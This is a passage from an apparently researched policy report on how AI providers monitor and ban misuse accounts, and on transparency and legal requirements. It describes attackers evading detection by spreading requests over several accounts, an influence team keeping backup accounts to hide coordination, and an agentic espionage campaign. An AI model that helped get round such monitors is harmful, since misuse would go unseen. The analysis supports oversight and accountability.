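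The sweep began with institutions rather than flagged messages, so it could find projects that no classifier had flagged. Its results could therefore be used to test the other methods. For example, if ten of the 35 efforts deserved attention and the usual checks had flagged four of those ten, the checks' recall on this group would be 40%. Anthropic doesn't say how many efforts deserved attention, how many of those the usual checks had flagged, or how many accounts it searched. The sweep could cover only users whose affiliation Anthropic had identified, and many users at these institutions hide behind VPNs and resellers, so 35 is probably an undercount.

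### 832 accounts and 13,873 observations

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest published set of cases. The three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done, then matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

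An observation appears to be one technique recorded for one account, since accounts average about 17 observations and the median account used 16 techniques. The total is therefore not a count of attacks or of successful detections. One user who wrote malware, disguised it and collected stolen files would add at least three observations.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Changes to Anthropic's classifiers could also affect the scores, which are partly based on them.

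The selection of accounts is a more serious problem for anyone studying divided tasks. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, and left out others that Anthropic had investigated and banned. A person who spreads unremarkable requests over several accounts leaves little detail in any of them. The study probably includes few such people, and it includes none whom Anthropic failed to catch.

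The number of techniques a user tried was only weakly correlated (0.27) with the user's risk score. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A monitor that ranked accounts by the variety of their suspicious requests would therefore have put some low-risk accounts above this group. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for such multistep autonomous activity. Because the study covered only accounts that had already been banned, its results can't show how well any signal separates attackers from ordinary users.

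### What ban totals count

Anthropic's ban totals go back to the second half of 2024, which *Platform Security* (Anthropic, 2025) covers. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
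|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but Anthropic doesn't break down the total by cause. It may have caught a larger share of the people misusing Claude, but it may also have had more users, faced more account farms or applied its rules more strictly. It also began to verify some users' identities in April 2026, which gave it another reason to close accounts.

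Many bans are for reasons other than harmful requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations as one reason for a ban, alongside breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. The total number of bans therefore includes people who evaded a regional block to get help with homework as well as people who wrote ransomware.

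Even a ban total limited to serious misuse wouldn't measure how well a provider detects it, because nobody knows how much misuse there was. If a provider catches 50 of 100 harmful accounts one year and 200 of 1,000 the next, its bans quadruple, but the share of harmful accounts it catches falls from 50% to 20%.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people behind them. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts from one operation when it closed Alibaba's first pool. If a provider stopped that operation in one period and 50 attackers with one account each in the next, its total would fall by 99% even though it had stopped far more attackers. OpenAI sometimes counts networks instead, and between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted and reported more than 40. That is closer to a count of actors, but it includes only the networks that OpenAI chose to write about.

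The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If every successful appeal in the first half of 2026 corrected an error, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of those it banned. Roughly 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If Anthropic was wrong about them as often as about those who did, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably lower, since an innocent person has more reason to appeal than someone with many disposable accounts. But some innocent people give up, and Anthropic may have rejected valid appeals.

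A range of 42,000 to 1.2 million is too wide to show whether the system makes few mistakes. The rise in the success rate from 3.3% to 10.6% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became better at correcting them. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures without the number of legitimate accounts.

### What companies could publish safely

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers would use the details to avoid detection, which is a realistic concern. OpenAI obtained a work report in which a Chinese influence team analysed Facebook's enforcement. The team planned to keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. A team like that would benefit from a list of the signals that link ChatGPT accounts.

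Attackers can learn even when providers withhold this information. Anthropic reports that one company trying to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. Providers also publish specific evidence when a case is over, including domain names, network addresses and the languages of the prompts. An attacker would learn much less from an overall error rate.

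The risk depends on the figure:

| Figure | What outsiders would learn | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by broad reason | How many concern misuse rather than location or payment fraud | Very little |
| Number of suspected actors as well as accounts | Whether a high total comes from a few large pools | Very little |
| Share of bans that a random review finds wrong | How precise the system is | Very little |
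| Share of bans based on links to another account | How often people lose access because of someone else's activity | That linking is common, but not how it works |
| Typical time from first violation to ban | How long misuse continues | Roughly how long an account lasts |
| Share of planted test projects caught | An estimate of recall | Possibly which kinds of misuse are easiest |
| Exact signals, thresholds and time windows | How the system reaches its decisions | How to avoid it |

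A random review would be the easiest to arrange. A provider could pick 1,000 bans at random, whether or not they were appealed, and have experienced reviewers examine each one without knowing the original decision. If they found 5% were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%, a much narrower range than Anthropic's.

Recall is harder to measure, because a random sample of ordinary accounts would contain hardly any attackers. A provider could instead have trusted testers carry out harmless imitations of divided projects over several weeks, some from one account and some from several. If its monitors caught 60 of 100 projects, recall on projects of that kind would be roughly 50% to 70%. The result wouldn't cover methods the testers hadn't thought of. The provider could publish the overall figure but give the breakdown by type of harm only to regulators or auditors,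 since publishing it might show attackers where detection is weakest.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, comes closest to requiring such figures. Services must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large ones twice a year, as explained in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reports must include appeal outcomes, the share of decisions made by automated tools and indicators of those tools' accuracy, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

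These rules cover only part of what an AI company does. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law and that the official templates don't always suit such a service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature, the custom versions called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. Both companies report only on activity in the EU.

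OpenAI records each action separately, so one piece of content can add several to the count. It also includes warnings in the category for suspensions of service, so that category does not show how many users were suspended. The accuracy indicators cover automated moderation in general, and a company could report them in full without revealing how often it wrongly connects two accounts.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under stricter rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers users' prompts, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *ChatGPT,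 Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The rules require it to assess and reduce risks to society and to undergo an independent audit each year. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined if it doesn't comply. The law sets the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to regulators rather than the public. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, asks them to keep monitoring a model after release and suggests methods such as privacy-preserving logs and information about breaches of usage restrictions. It also asks companies to give independent evaluators access to their models, but this doesn't mean access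 to account histories. Nothing in the code requires a company to publish its bans, the share of misuse it detects, or the accounts it wrongly links. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These are mainly catastrophic harm that has already occurred, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and models that deceive their developers. Developers would probably not have to report a user who collected the parts of a weapon through ten accounts but hurt nobody.

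SB 53 lets companies remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't currently require companies to disclose thresholds or error rates for account-level detection, but the same approach would suit both, since a company could publish its error rates while withholding its thresholds.

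### Outside tests

No outside body appears to have published a test of how well any of the six providers links sessions or accounts. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, but mostly by looking for jailbreaks that get past refusals and classifiers. The Imperial College team tested whether Anthropic's usage data exposed users, not whether Anthropic could find attackers in it.

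The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles complaints in Europe. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's official form. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. That is a poor result for a channel that could bring in outside tips, but the test didn't cover misuse spread across sessions or banned users who return.

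Outsiders would find it difficult to test account-level detection without the provider's help. They would need separate payment cards, devices and connections, and the evasion they were imitating would break the provider's rules. If the provider banned their accounts, they couldn't tell whether it had recognized the project, noticed a suspicious card or flagged one careless message. If it didn't ban them, its monitors might still have flagged the accounts for a review that nobody had carried out yet. With the provider's cooperation, testers could compare their records with its logs to see which accounts it had linked.

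The DSA audits of ChatGPT may offer the first opportunity to find out how many banned users OpenAI catches when they return. Auditors can demand data and explanations that the public doesn't get, but their task is to check compliance with the DSA as a whole, and the law doesn't specifically require them to test the detection of returning users.
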